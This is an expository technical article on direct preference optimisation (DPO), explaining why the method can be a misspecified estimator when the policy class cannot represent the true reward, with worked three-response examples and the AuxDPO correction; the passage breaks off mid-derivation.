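# Direct preference optimisation as a misspecified estimator, and the proposed corrections

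## What DPO estimates and what it assumes

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains one model to score responses and then trains the language model, by trial and error, to earn high scores. DPO skips the scoring model and the trial and error, and fits the language model to the judgements with one supervised loss, much as one would train a classifier. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF, and companies and open-source developers adopted it widely.

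Besides claiming good test results, Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the RLHF objective, so a model that minimises the loss should also be the model that RLHF would reach. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, and several other groups accept the algebra but dispute its premises. They argue that DPO can converge to the wrong model however many judgements it is trained on, because real language models do not satisfy an assumption behind the derivation.

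### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, two responses, and a labeller's choice between them. The preferred response is usually written $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. The language model is represented as a *policy* $\pi$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$.

Labellers disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, so a theory of such data has to specify how often one response beats another. Most work on DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, which, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, goes back to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and owes its name to Bradley and Terry's paper of 1952. Under this model every response has a hidden score, its *true reward* $r^*(x,y)$, and the chance of winning a comparison depends on the difference between two scores:

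$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The probability is 50% when the two scores are equal, 73% when $y_1$ scores 1 higher, and 88% when it scores 2 higher.

Because the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two scores, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparison data cannot reveal the absolute level of the scores. Ten responses to a prompt form 45 pairs, and in principle each pair could have its own probability, but the model derives all 45 from nine free numbers. Fang and colleagues note that this makes the model less expressive, since some patterns of preference do not fit any set of scores.

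### Two-stage RLHF

The pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues wanted to shorten begins with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. This model serves as the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and stays fixed from then on. Developers next train a separate reward model $r_\phi$, choosing the parameters $\phi$ that make the observed choices most probable. In other words, they minimise

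$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

That completes the first stage. In the second, they train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

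The KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and grows large when $\pi$ puts weight on responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ almost never gives. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point. The penalty is useful because a reward model is accurate only for text like its training data, and an unrestrained policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

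The same objective, with the true reward $r^*$ in place of $r_\phi$, is a standard for judging any method. The *preference-optimal policy* is the policy in the *policy class* with the highest expected true reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The policy class is the set of all policies that a given model can express by changing its trainable parameters. It is *tabular* if it contains every distribution, as though the model stored a separate adjustable probability for each possible response.

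The second stage requires much of the computation. The objective is an average over the policy's own samples, and gradients cannot pass through the discrete step of sampling text. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and have to generate new responses throughout training.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

On paper, the second stage has an exact solution, provided that the policy class is tabular. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimising

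$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where the partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of $\pi_r$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) - \log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not involve $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two arguments coincide, so the optimum is $\pi = \pi_r$. The best policy takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

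Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but it was hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Any reward therefore equals a log-ratio between its own optimal policy and the reference policy, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The next step is to write the true reward in this form, with $\pi^*$ for its optimal policy, and to insert it into the Bradley-Terry formula. That formula subtracts the score of one response from the score of another response to the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both scores and cancels. Let $\rho_\pi(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which a policy $\pi$ multiplies the reference probability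 of a response. What is left is then

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_{\pi^*}(y_1) - \beta \log \rho_{\pi^*}(y_2)\big).$$

The intractable sum has gone, and so has the reward. What remains is a statistical model of labellers' choices in which the only unknown is a policy. Putting a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the observed choices yields the DPO loss:

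$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the policy's *implicit reward*. Replacing $r_\phi$ with $\hat r_\theta$ in the loss of the RLHF reward model gives the DPO loss, so the language model also serves as the reward model. Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$, which is largest for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order.

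The expression inside $\sigma$ can also be written using each policy's *pair log-ratio*, which is the log-probability it gives $y_w$ minus the log-probability it gives $y_l$. The expression equals $\beta$ times the difference between the trained policy's pair log-ratio and the reference policy's. The loss therefore depends on how the pair log-ratio has changed from its reference value, regardless of which response the reference policy favoured.

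Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function can be written as a log-ratio after a shift by some constant for each prompt, as long as the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. This log-ratio is unique, and the shift changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. Their proof, however, lets the policy be any distribution. Gopalan and colleagues challenge this premise. A transformer with a limited number of parameters cannot produce every assignment of probabilities to texts, so some log-ratios may not correspond to any setting of the model's parameters.

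### Maximum likelihood under a wrong model

DPO is a maximum likelihood estimator. An *estimator* is a rule that turns data into an estimate, and DPO turns preference pairs into a policy. If DPO is to substitute for RLHF, its *target* is the preference-optimal policy. *Bias* strictly means the average gap between estimate and target over repeated datasets. Part of that gap usually shrinks as data accumulate. The dispute over DPO concerns the part that does not, which statisticians call *inconsistency*. A statistical model is *misspecified* if it does not include the process that produced the data. A reward or a policy is *realisable* if it is in the class the learner searches.

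White (1982) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* that the maximum likelihood estimate still converges to a well-defined limit when the model is misspecified. This limit is the member of the model class with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, and it may or may not give the correct value for the quantity of interest. The lecture notes *Model Selection* (2019) contain a short derivation. The average log-likelihood approaches its expected value, and the parameters that maximise this expected value also minimise the divergence.

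"Closest" here means closest in predicting the data, which for DPO are the labellers' choices. When the policy class excludes the optimal policy, preference learning converges to the policy in the class that best fits the preferences. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that, without further conditions, this need not be the available policy nearest to the optimal one.

The limit also depends on where the data lie. Suppose that an output equals the square of its input, and two analysts each fit a straight line to it. One has inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and finds a slope of 1. The other has inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2 and finds a slope of 3. Each has found the best line for their data, and more data over the same ranges would not reconcile them. They would have agreed if the true relation were a straight line. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) illustrates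 the same contrast and warns that ignoring the distribution of the inputs is perilous when the model may be wrong. In *Models as Approximations — Part II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) use the contrast to define an estimated quantity as well specified if its value does not depend on how the inputs are distributed.

### A case in which every assumption holds

The smallest useful example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Gopalan and colleagues use these rewards to show that DPO can fail when the policy has only one adjustable parameter. In this example, the policy can instead be any distribution over the three responses, the reference policy assigns each a probability of one third, and $\beta = 1$.

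The closed-form solution multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The three factors are 2.718, 7.389 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives the optimal probabilities.

| Response | True reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Implicit reward at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.245 | −0.309 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.691 |
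| 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.090 | −1.309 |

The optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.575 and a KL penalty of 0.266, for a net value of 1.309. Always giving response 2 would raise the expected reward to 2, but it would also raise the penalty to 1.099, leaving a net value of 0.901. That is worse than the reference policy, which has an expected reward of 1 and no penalty. The last column of the table equals the true rewards minus 1.309, which is the constant $\beta \log Z$ from the derivation.

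DPO uses only the labellers' choices, not these rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers prefer response 2 to response 1 in 73.1% of comparisons, response 1 to response 3 in 73.1%, and response 2 to response 3 in 88.1%. With unlimited data, the observed proportions equal these figures. The DPO loss is then a sum of three terms, one for each pair, weighted by how often the pair appears. Each term reaches its minimum when the difference between the two implicit rewards equals the difference between the true rewards, which is 1, 1 and 2 for the pairs in the order above. Only the optimal policy in the table meets all three conditions. Because this policy minimises every term, the weights do not affect the result. A dataset in which 98% of the comparisons are between response 1 and response 3 leads to the same policy as a balanced one.

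The pair counts must be positive, or at least the compared pairs must connect all the responses. If response 2 never appeared in a comparison, the data would not determine its probability. Fang and colleagues explain that, for Bradley-Terry models in general, a global ranking requires comparisons that link all the items, either directly or through other items.

The condition of unlimited data also matters, because in a small sample response 2 might win every comparison it enters. The loss would then keep falling as the probability of response 2 approached one, without ever reaching a minimum. Rafailov and colleagues cite Bong and Rinaldo (2021) for the consistency of DPO. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* studies when the Bradley-Terry likelihood has a maximum and how large the error of the estimate is, for any pattern of comparisons. Its results assume the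 Bradley-Terry model, so they do not guarantee consistency where that model is wrong.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) proved the general version of the example in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. If the reward model class contains the true reward, the policy class contains the optimal policy, and data and computation are unlimited, then two-stage RLHF and DPO both attain the optimal value.

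### Why the frequency of pairs matters only to a wrong model

The example behaves as it does because the likelihood in DPO is conditional on the pairs. The probability of a data point is the probability that a particular pair reaches the labeller, multiplied by the probability that the labeller then chooses $y_w$. Only the latter depends on $\theta$, so the frequency of pairs plays no part in what the model has to explain. It survives only as a set of weights. For data with pair counts $n_{y,y'}$ on one prompt, the loss under unlimited labelling is

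$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \text{constant} + \sum_{\{y,y'\}} n_{y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \succ y') \,\big\|\, p_\theta(y \succ y')\big),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the choice probability that the implicit reward predicts, and each divergence compares two coins with different chances of heads. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved this decomposition for Bradley-Terry learning in general, and Gopalan and colleagues proved it for DPO.

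If some policy in the class predicts every choice probability correctly, it makes all the divergences zero and so minimises the sum whatever the weights. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a correct model recovers the preferences for every pair in the data. If no policy in the class predicts them all correctly, lowering the error on one pair raises it on another, and the counts determine the trade-off. A skewed choice of pairs therefore determines which wrong answer an incorrect model gives, although it does not bias a correct model. In the single-parameter version of the example, the counts alone can determine whether DPO favours the best response or a worse one.

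This makes the origin of the pairs more important than the derivation suggests. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both responses from the reference policy. Two responses that each have a probability of 1% then appear together in about one comparison in 5,000, so errors on that pair add almost nothing to the loss. In practice, developers often reuse public datasets, and each pair's weight in the loss then depends on whatever models produced those responses. Neither weighting bears any particular relation to which pairs matter for finding the preference-optimal policy.

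The argument assumes that nobody selects the pairs by their outcome. If a curator discarded every comparison that the shorter response won, the remaining choices would no longer reflect the labellers' preferences, and even a correctly specified model would learn the curator's rule. Fang and colleagues make the related point that standard Bradley-Terry analyses treat the choice of which items to compare as independent of the items' strengths, though the two may be linked in real comparison data.

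Four parts of the derivation can fail in practice. The preference model fails when no scores can reproduce the labellers' choices, and Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that enlarging the network does not remove the resulting error. The policy class fails when the model cannot express the true reward as an implicit reward, which Gopalan and colleagues consider typical for language models. The reference policy fails, according to Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, when it ranks the preferred response so low that even the preference-optimal policy still favours the other one, which the algebra above does not rule out. Coverage, the extent to which the data include the responses that the trained policy might produce, fails when some responses hardly ever appear. In a three-response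 experiment in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), one response made up 93% of the samples, and DPO did badly because it could not estimate the rewards of the rare responses accurately.

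## A policy class too small for the reward

Gopalan and colleagues drop the assumption of a tabular policy class, so the policy has fewer adjustable parameters than there are responses to score. They keep the other assumptions: labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, labels are unlimited, and the optimiser finds the exact minimum of the loss. They show that this change alone can make DPO return a worse policy than the one it started from.

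### DPO as a projection

Suppose there are $m$ possible combinations of prompt and response. A reward function is then a list of $m$ numbers, or a point in $m$-dimensional space. Each setting of the model's $d$ trainable parameters gives one implicit reward, and these rewards form a surface $\mathcal{R}$ of at most $d$ dimensions. In the tabular case, $\mathcal{R}$ contains every reward, if one ignores constants added to all the scores for a prompt. For a language model, $m$ is far larger than $d$, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens to a single prompt.

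With unlimited labels, the DPO loss is a constant plus the count-weighted sum of KL divergences given earlier. The proof is short. If one response beats another with true probability $p^*$, and a reward $r$ predicts $p_r$, the average loss on that pair is

$$-p^* \log p_r - (1-p^*)\log(1-p_r) = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_r).$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ measures how unpredictable the labellers are, and no parameter of the model affects it. Only the divergences therefore determine the implicit reward that DPO finds:

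$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{\{y,y'\}} n_{y,y'}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \succ y') \,\|\, p_r(y \succ y')\big).$$

DPO projects the true reward onto the surface of implicit rewards that the policy class can express. It finds the point on that surface that minimises the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by its count in the data. When the probabilities are close to one half, each pair's divergence is roughly one eighth of the squared error in its reward difference, so the projection resembles a weighted least-squares fit. The counts affect the result only if the true reward lies off the surface.

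Gopalan and colleagues call this a "reverse-KL" projection, which is the opposite of common usage. Most authors call a divergence *forward* when the true distribution comes first and the model second, as it does here and in maximum likelihood generally. The reverse form puts the model first, as in the second stage of RLHF, which minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The label could therefore suggest, wrongly, that DPO and RLHF project in the same way. The DPO divergence also compares distributions over the two possible outcomes of a labeller's choice, whereas the RLHF divergence compares distributions over whole responses.

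### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues use the three responses from the earlier example, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but restrict the policy to probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at $\theta_0 = 0$, the uniform policy, which has an expected reward of 1. Raising $\theta$ shifts probability towards response 1, and lowering it shifts probability towards response 2, the best one.

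Write $\varphi = \beta(\theta - \theta_0)$. Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards of the three responses are $\varphi$, $-\varphi$ and 0. Response 3 always falls between the other two, although its true reward is the lowest, so no value of $\theta$ reproduces the true order. The implicit reward differences are $2\varphi$ between responses 1 and 2, $\varphi$ between 1 and 3, and $-\varphi$ between 2 and 3. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the first-order condition

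$$2n_{12}\big[\sigma(2\varphi) - \sigma(-1)\big] + n_{31}\big[\sigma(\varphi) - \sigma(1)\big] + n_{23}\big[\sigma(\varphi) - \sigma(-2)\big] = 0.$$

Each bracket is the predicted probability minus the true probability that one response beats another: 1 over 2, 1 over 3, and 3 over 2. The factor of 2 arises because the difference between responses 1 and 2 changes twice as fast with $\varphi$ as the other two differences.

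The three brackets are zero at different values of $\varphi$. Data on responses 1 and 2 alone would give $\varphi = -0.5$, data on 2 and 3 alone would give $-2$, and data on 1 and 3 alone would give $+1$. A dataset with all three pairs can give any value between $-2$ and $1$, depending on the counts.

With $\beta = 1$ and 5 comparisons of responses 1 and 2, 5 of 2 and 3, and 50 of 3 and 1, the solution is $\theta = 0.40$. The three terms are about 4.2, −6.6 and 2.4, which cancel. The policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, so response 2, the best, is now the least likely, and expected reward falls from 1 to 0.895. With 10 comparisons of each pair, $\theta$ is −0.43, the probability of the best response rises to 0.48, and expected reward rises to 1.17.

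The preference-optimal policy in this class at $\beta = 1$ has $\theta$ of about −1.0 and an expected reward of 1.42. With equal counts, DPO moves toward this policy but gets less than half of the way there.

Gopalan and colleagues obtain their general results for large $\beta$, where the policy stays close to its starting point and the surface of implicit rewards is nearly flat. The example does not need that approximation, because its normalising constant cancels from every difference between implicit rewards, leaving an expression that is exactly linear in $\theta$. The first-order condition contains $\beta$ only through $\varphi$, so a larger $\beta$ makes the policy move less, but in the same direction. At $\beta = 10$ the skewed counts give $\theta = 0.04$ and an expected reward of 0.987.

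### Reversed preferences, lower reward and dependence on counts

Gopalan and colleagues list three failures: DPO can reverse the order of preferences, it can lower the expected reward, and its result depends on the pair counts. In the example with a uniform start, the first two seem to be the same, because any positive $\theta$ both favours response 1 over response 2 and lowers the expected reward. Starting the same model from $\theta_0 = 2$ separates them. The reference policy then gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12.

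| Starting θ | Counts for pairs 1-2, 2-3, 3-1 | θ after DPO | Pairs that the implicit reward misorders | Expected reward before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 1-2 and 2-3 | 1.00, 0.90 |
| 0 | 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 3-1 | 1.00, 1.17 |
| 2 | 5, 5, 50 | 2.40 | 1-2 and 2-3 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| 2 | 10, 10, 10 | 1.57 | 3-1 | 0.90, 0.87 |

*Preference reversal* is unavoidable in every row because response 3 can never come last. The preference-optimal policy for the uniform start also ranks response 3 above response 1, so a reversed pair alone does not show that DPO has done worse than the model allows. The reversal in the first row is more serious because it demotes the best response when a better policy was available in the same class.

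An expected reward below the starting policy's is stronger evidence of failure, because two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot produce it. The starting policy has no KL penalty, so its objective value equals its expected reward. The RLHF optimum has at least that objective value, and since the KL penalty is never negative, its expected reward must be at least as high as the starting policy's. This guarantee can fail if the reward model is imperfect.

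In the last row, the reward falls even though training raises the probability of the best response. Response 2 gains about 0.02 of probability and response 3 about 0.05, all of it from response 1. The preference-optimal policy from this start lies in the other direction, at a $\theta$ of about 2.7.

*Dependence on pair counts* makes the other failures hard to anticipate. From the uniform start, DPO moves the wrong way whenever $n_{31}$ exceeds $2n_{12} + 1.65\,n_{23}$. With 5 comparisons of each of the other pairs, the threshold is about 18. Balancing the counts does not always prevent this, since from $\theta_0 = 2$ training on the balanced data lowers the reward and training on the skewed data raises it. To know which counts are safe, a developer would need to know the true rewards, which the preference data were meant to reveal.

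### Why more data and a better optimiser do not help

Multiplying all the counts by a thousand scales every term of the first-order condition equally, so the solution does not change. The calculation already uses the exact choice probabilities, so it has no sampling error that more labels could remove. Gopalan and colleagues contrast this failure with those that other researchers have traced to scarce data. The responses are also well covered, since the reference policy gives each of them a probability of one third.

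A different mixture of data would help. Raising the number of comparisons between responses 1 and 2 from 5 to 21, with the other counts fixed, is enough to turn $\theta$ negative. But collecting more data in the original proportions only concentrates DPO's estimate more tightly around 0.40.

The loss in this example is convex in $\theta$ and has a single minimum, which any competent optimiser reaches, so optimisation is not at fault. Stopping early would do less damage. Other researchers had shown that a single gradient step on the DPO loss can reduce the probability of preferred responses. Gopalan and colleagues study the minimiser, so their result does not depend on the path training takes. They also distinguish their result from Shi and colleagues' earlier example, which relies on a symmetric reward and shows DPO merely failing to move from the starting policy.

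### Whether a large model is close to tabular

In the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) argues that even a large language model can be too small to represent every reward function. The model may have 7 or 13 billion parameters, but a reward function must score every possible response to every possible prompt.

This count proves that some rewards lie outside the policy class, but not that the true reward is one of them or that it lies far away. Human preferences presumably follow regularities, such as a liking for correct answers, rather than forming an arbitrary list of $10^{500}$ numbers. A model with far fewer parameters than there are responses might capture those regularities well. The relevant quantity is the distance from the true reward to the surface, which cannot be determined from the number of dimensions alone.

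Theory offers limited help with the distance. Wills and colleagues bound the part of the excess loss that comes from limited network capacity, assuming that the target score varies smoothly with its inputs. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, a large enough network makes this part as small as one likes. For the smoothest targets they consider, the bound shrinks in proportion to $(LN)^{-4/D}$, where $L$ and $N$ scale the depth and width of the network and $D$ is the input dimension. With four input dimensions, doubling $LN$ halves the bound. With 400, halving it requires multiplying $LN$ by $2^{100}$. Real networks may do much better than this upper bound. The policies analysed also differ from ordinary language models, because a separate score network reweights the reference policy and the result must be normalised over all responses.

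The objection is stronger for the training set. The largest model Gopalan and colleagues test has about 8 billion trainable parameters, and their main training source, the UltraFeedback preference dataset, has about 340,000 rows, which gives more than 20,000 parameters for each comparison. A model this large can probably match almost any set of choice probabilities on those pairs. If it can, improving the fit on one pair need not worsen the fit on another, and the conflict behind the three-response example does not arise on the training data.

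A large model can fit every comparison in its dataset and still have an implicit reward that is wrong for responses outside it. The policy will produce responses that no labeller compared, and their probabilities depend on how the model generalises. A truly tabular model would be useless here, because adjusting the probabilities of two responses would leave the relative probabilities of all the others unchanged. Language models generalise because their responses share parameters, and this sharing also keeps them from being tabular.

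The projection result applies only in the limit where the data determine the best point on the surface. When parameters greatly outnumber comparisons, many points fit the data equally well, and the architecture and training procedure determine which one the developer gets. The result shows that DPO converges to the wrong policy when the true reward is unrealisable, but it does not estimate how large the error will be in a run on a few hundred thousand comparisons.

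Training also keeps large models from using their full flexibility. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider datasets with two responses per prompt and a single label, which some public datasets resemble. In such data the preferred response wins every comparison, so the loss of a sufficiently flexible model has no minimum, and the policy it moves towards does not depend on the reference policy at any value of $\beta$. Developers prevent this with early stopping, weight decay and similar restraints, which Hu and colleagues treat as limits on the policy class. For instance, a single pass through the data at a fixed learning rate confines the model to policies that it can reach in that many steps.

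They prove that DPO and RLHF can have different optima under such a constraint, even if RLHF uses the true reward. They compare the discrepancy to that between forward and reverse KL under a constraint. In a test with three responses and a separate parameter for each, they added the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives. The two methods gave nearly identical policies without the penalty, and the distance between them grew considerably as the penalty increased. The policy class could represent the optimum, so a shortage of parameters cannot explain the gap. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also examines how such constraints affect the link between DPO and RLHF.

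These results are evidence against the claim that size alone restores the equivalence, but they rely on a different explanation of the failure. Gopalan and colleagues attribute it to limited expressiveness, which a larger model would reduce, whereas Hu and colleagues attribute it to restrictions on training, which larger models need at least as much as small ones.

Gopalan and colleagues tested the effect of capacity by training only the last 25%, 50% or 75% of a model's layers, or all of them. Accuracy generally rose with the share of layers trained, with diminishing returns beyond 75%, and their proposed correction to DPO helped most in the most restricted settings. Misspecification would produce this pattern, but a more flexible model can also improve for reasons unrelated to the projection, so rising accuracy does not isolate the cause. The finding is most relevant to developers who fine-tune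 with low-rank adapters, which train a small set of added parameters and leave the rest of the model fixed.

### What the one-parameter example can establish

The example is small, but it is enough to refute the claim that DPO always finds the best policy in the class it searches. It also shows what the failure requires: responses must share parameters, the true reward must lie off the surface, and the pair counts must favour the comparisons that pull the shared parameters the wrong way. Large models share parameters between responses, and real datasets are uneven.

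The example is a much weaker guide to how often such failures occur or how severe they are. Its single parameter forces response 2 down whenever response 1 goes up relative to response 3. A large model can adjust any three particular responses almost independently, so it is unlikely to fail in exactly this way. A comparable failure would have to involve broad groups of responses. For example, training on many comparisons of one kind might change the tone or length of the model's answers in a way that made its answers to other prompts worse.

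The example also depends on its skewed counts. If both responses in each pair came from the uniform reference policy, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend, the three pairs would appear equally often and DPO would move in the right direction. More generally, when reward differences are small and $\beta$ is large, the projection becomes a least-squares fit. Sampling from the reference policy gives that fit the same weights as the RLHF objective, so the two methods agree to a first approximation. In the example, equal counts give $\beta\theta = -0.43$, while the RLHF solution approaches $\beta\theta = -0.5$ as $\beta$ grows. The agreement is poorer at $\beta = 1$, where the RLHF solution is about −1.0, and no similar result holds for a reused dataset whose responses came from other models.

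## AuxDPO and its free correction terms

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which keeps DPO's single supervised loss but adds an *offset*, a freely adjustable number, to the implicit reward of each response. The offsets are meant to absorb the part of the true reward that the policy class cannot express, so that the policy's parameters do not have to. Without some restriction, though, the offsets could account for every choice the labellers made and leave the policy nothing to learn. Gopalan and colleagues derive the restriction by working out which differences between rewards have no effect on the policy that RLHF produces.

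### RLHF near the reference policy

When $\beta$ is large, RLHF keeps the trained parameters $\theta$ close to the parameters $\theta_0$ of the reference policy, and its objective is nearly quadratic. Let $g(x,y)$ be the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ at $\theta_0$. It is a list of $d$ numbers, one for each trainable parameter, giving the rate at which the log-probability of $y$ changes as that parameter increases. Collect these lists in a matrix $A$ with one column for each of the $m$ combinations of prompt and response. Each column is $g(x,y)$ multiplied by the probability that the prompt $x$ comes up and the reference policy answers it with $y$. The RLHF objective is then approximately

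$$\text{constant} + (\theta - \theta_0)^\top A\, r^* - \frac{\beta}{2}\,(\theta - \theta_0)^\top F\,(\theta - \theta_0), \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[g\, g^\top\big].$$

The middle term is the change in expected reward, and the last term is the KL penalty. $F$ is the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how much a small change in the parameters alters the policy's distribution over responses. Parameter changes of equal size can alter the distribution by very different amounts, and the KL penalty depends on how much the distribution changes.

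Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimum:

$$\theta_{\text{RLHF}} = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\, F^{-1} A\, r^*.$$

If $F$ has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse replaces $F^{-1}$. The product $A r^*$ is the ordinary gradient of the expected reward. Multiplying it by $F^{-1}$ gives the *natural gradient*, the direction that gains the most reward for a given change in the distribution. Under a strong penalty, RLHF therefore amounts to one natural-gradient step whose size is proportional to $1/\beta$.

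In the one-parameter example with a uniform start, the three responses each have probability 1/3 and their gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so $A$ is the row $(1/3, -1/3, 0)$ and $F$ is 2/3. With true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, $A r^*$ is −1/3. The RLHF step therefore gives $\theta = -0.5/\beta$, which moves the policy toward the best response.

### Rewards that lead to the same policy

The true reward enters the formula for $\theta_{\text{RLHF}}$ only through the product $A r^*$. Two reward functions with the same product therefore lead to the same policy, however much they differ otherwise. Their difference is a vector $\delta$ with $A\delta = 0$, and the set of all such vectors is the *null space* of $A$. Written out, the condition is

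$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\, g(x,y)\big] = 0.$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the expected value of $\delta$ changes as the parameters move away from $\theta_0$. If it is zero, no small change to the policy can increase that expected value, so $\delta$ does not cause RLHF to change the policy.

For the three responses, the condition reduces to $\delta_1 = \delta_2$. A small increase in $\theta$ gives response 1 exactly the probability that it takes from response 2, so a bonus paid equally for both has no effect on the choice of $\theta$. The true rewards split into two parts, shown here for the RLHF step:

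$$(1,\, 2,\, 0) = (-0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0) + (1.5,\, 1.5,\, 0).$$

The left part is the implicit reward of the policy that RLHF reaches, and the right part lies in the null space. DPO cannot represent the right part, so it distorts $\theta$ to fit it as closely as possible. The pair counts determine the distortion.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in this local approximation, each policy in the class corresponds to one set of equivalent rewards. The policy's implicit reward is the member of that set with the smallest average square under the reference policy. For a tabular policy class, the set contains only the implicit reward and versions of it shifted by a constant for each prompt, so AuxDPO would have nothing to correct.

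### The corrected loss

AuxDPO replaces $\hat r_\theta$ with $\hat r_\theta + \delta$ in the DPO loss and minimises over $\theta$ and $\delta$ together, subject to $A\delta = 0$. Near the reference policy, the implicit rewards and the null space of $A$ together span all $m$ dimensions, so some combination of the two equals the true reward. The loss then reaches its lowest possible value, every predicted choice probability is correct, and the pair counts no longer affect the answer.

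The example shows the mechanism. Let both of the first two responses have the offset $a$, let the third have $b$, and write $\varphi = \beta\theta$ as before. The three predicted reward differences have to match the true ones:

$$2\varphi = -1, \qquad \varphi + a - b = 1, \qquad -\varphi + a - b = 2.$$

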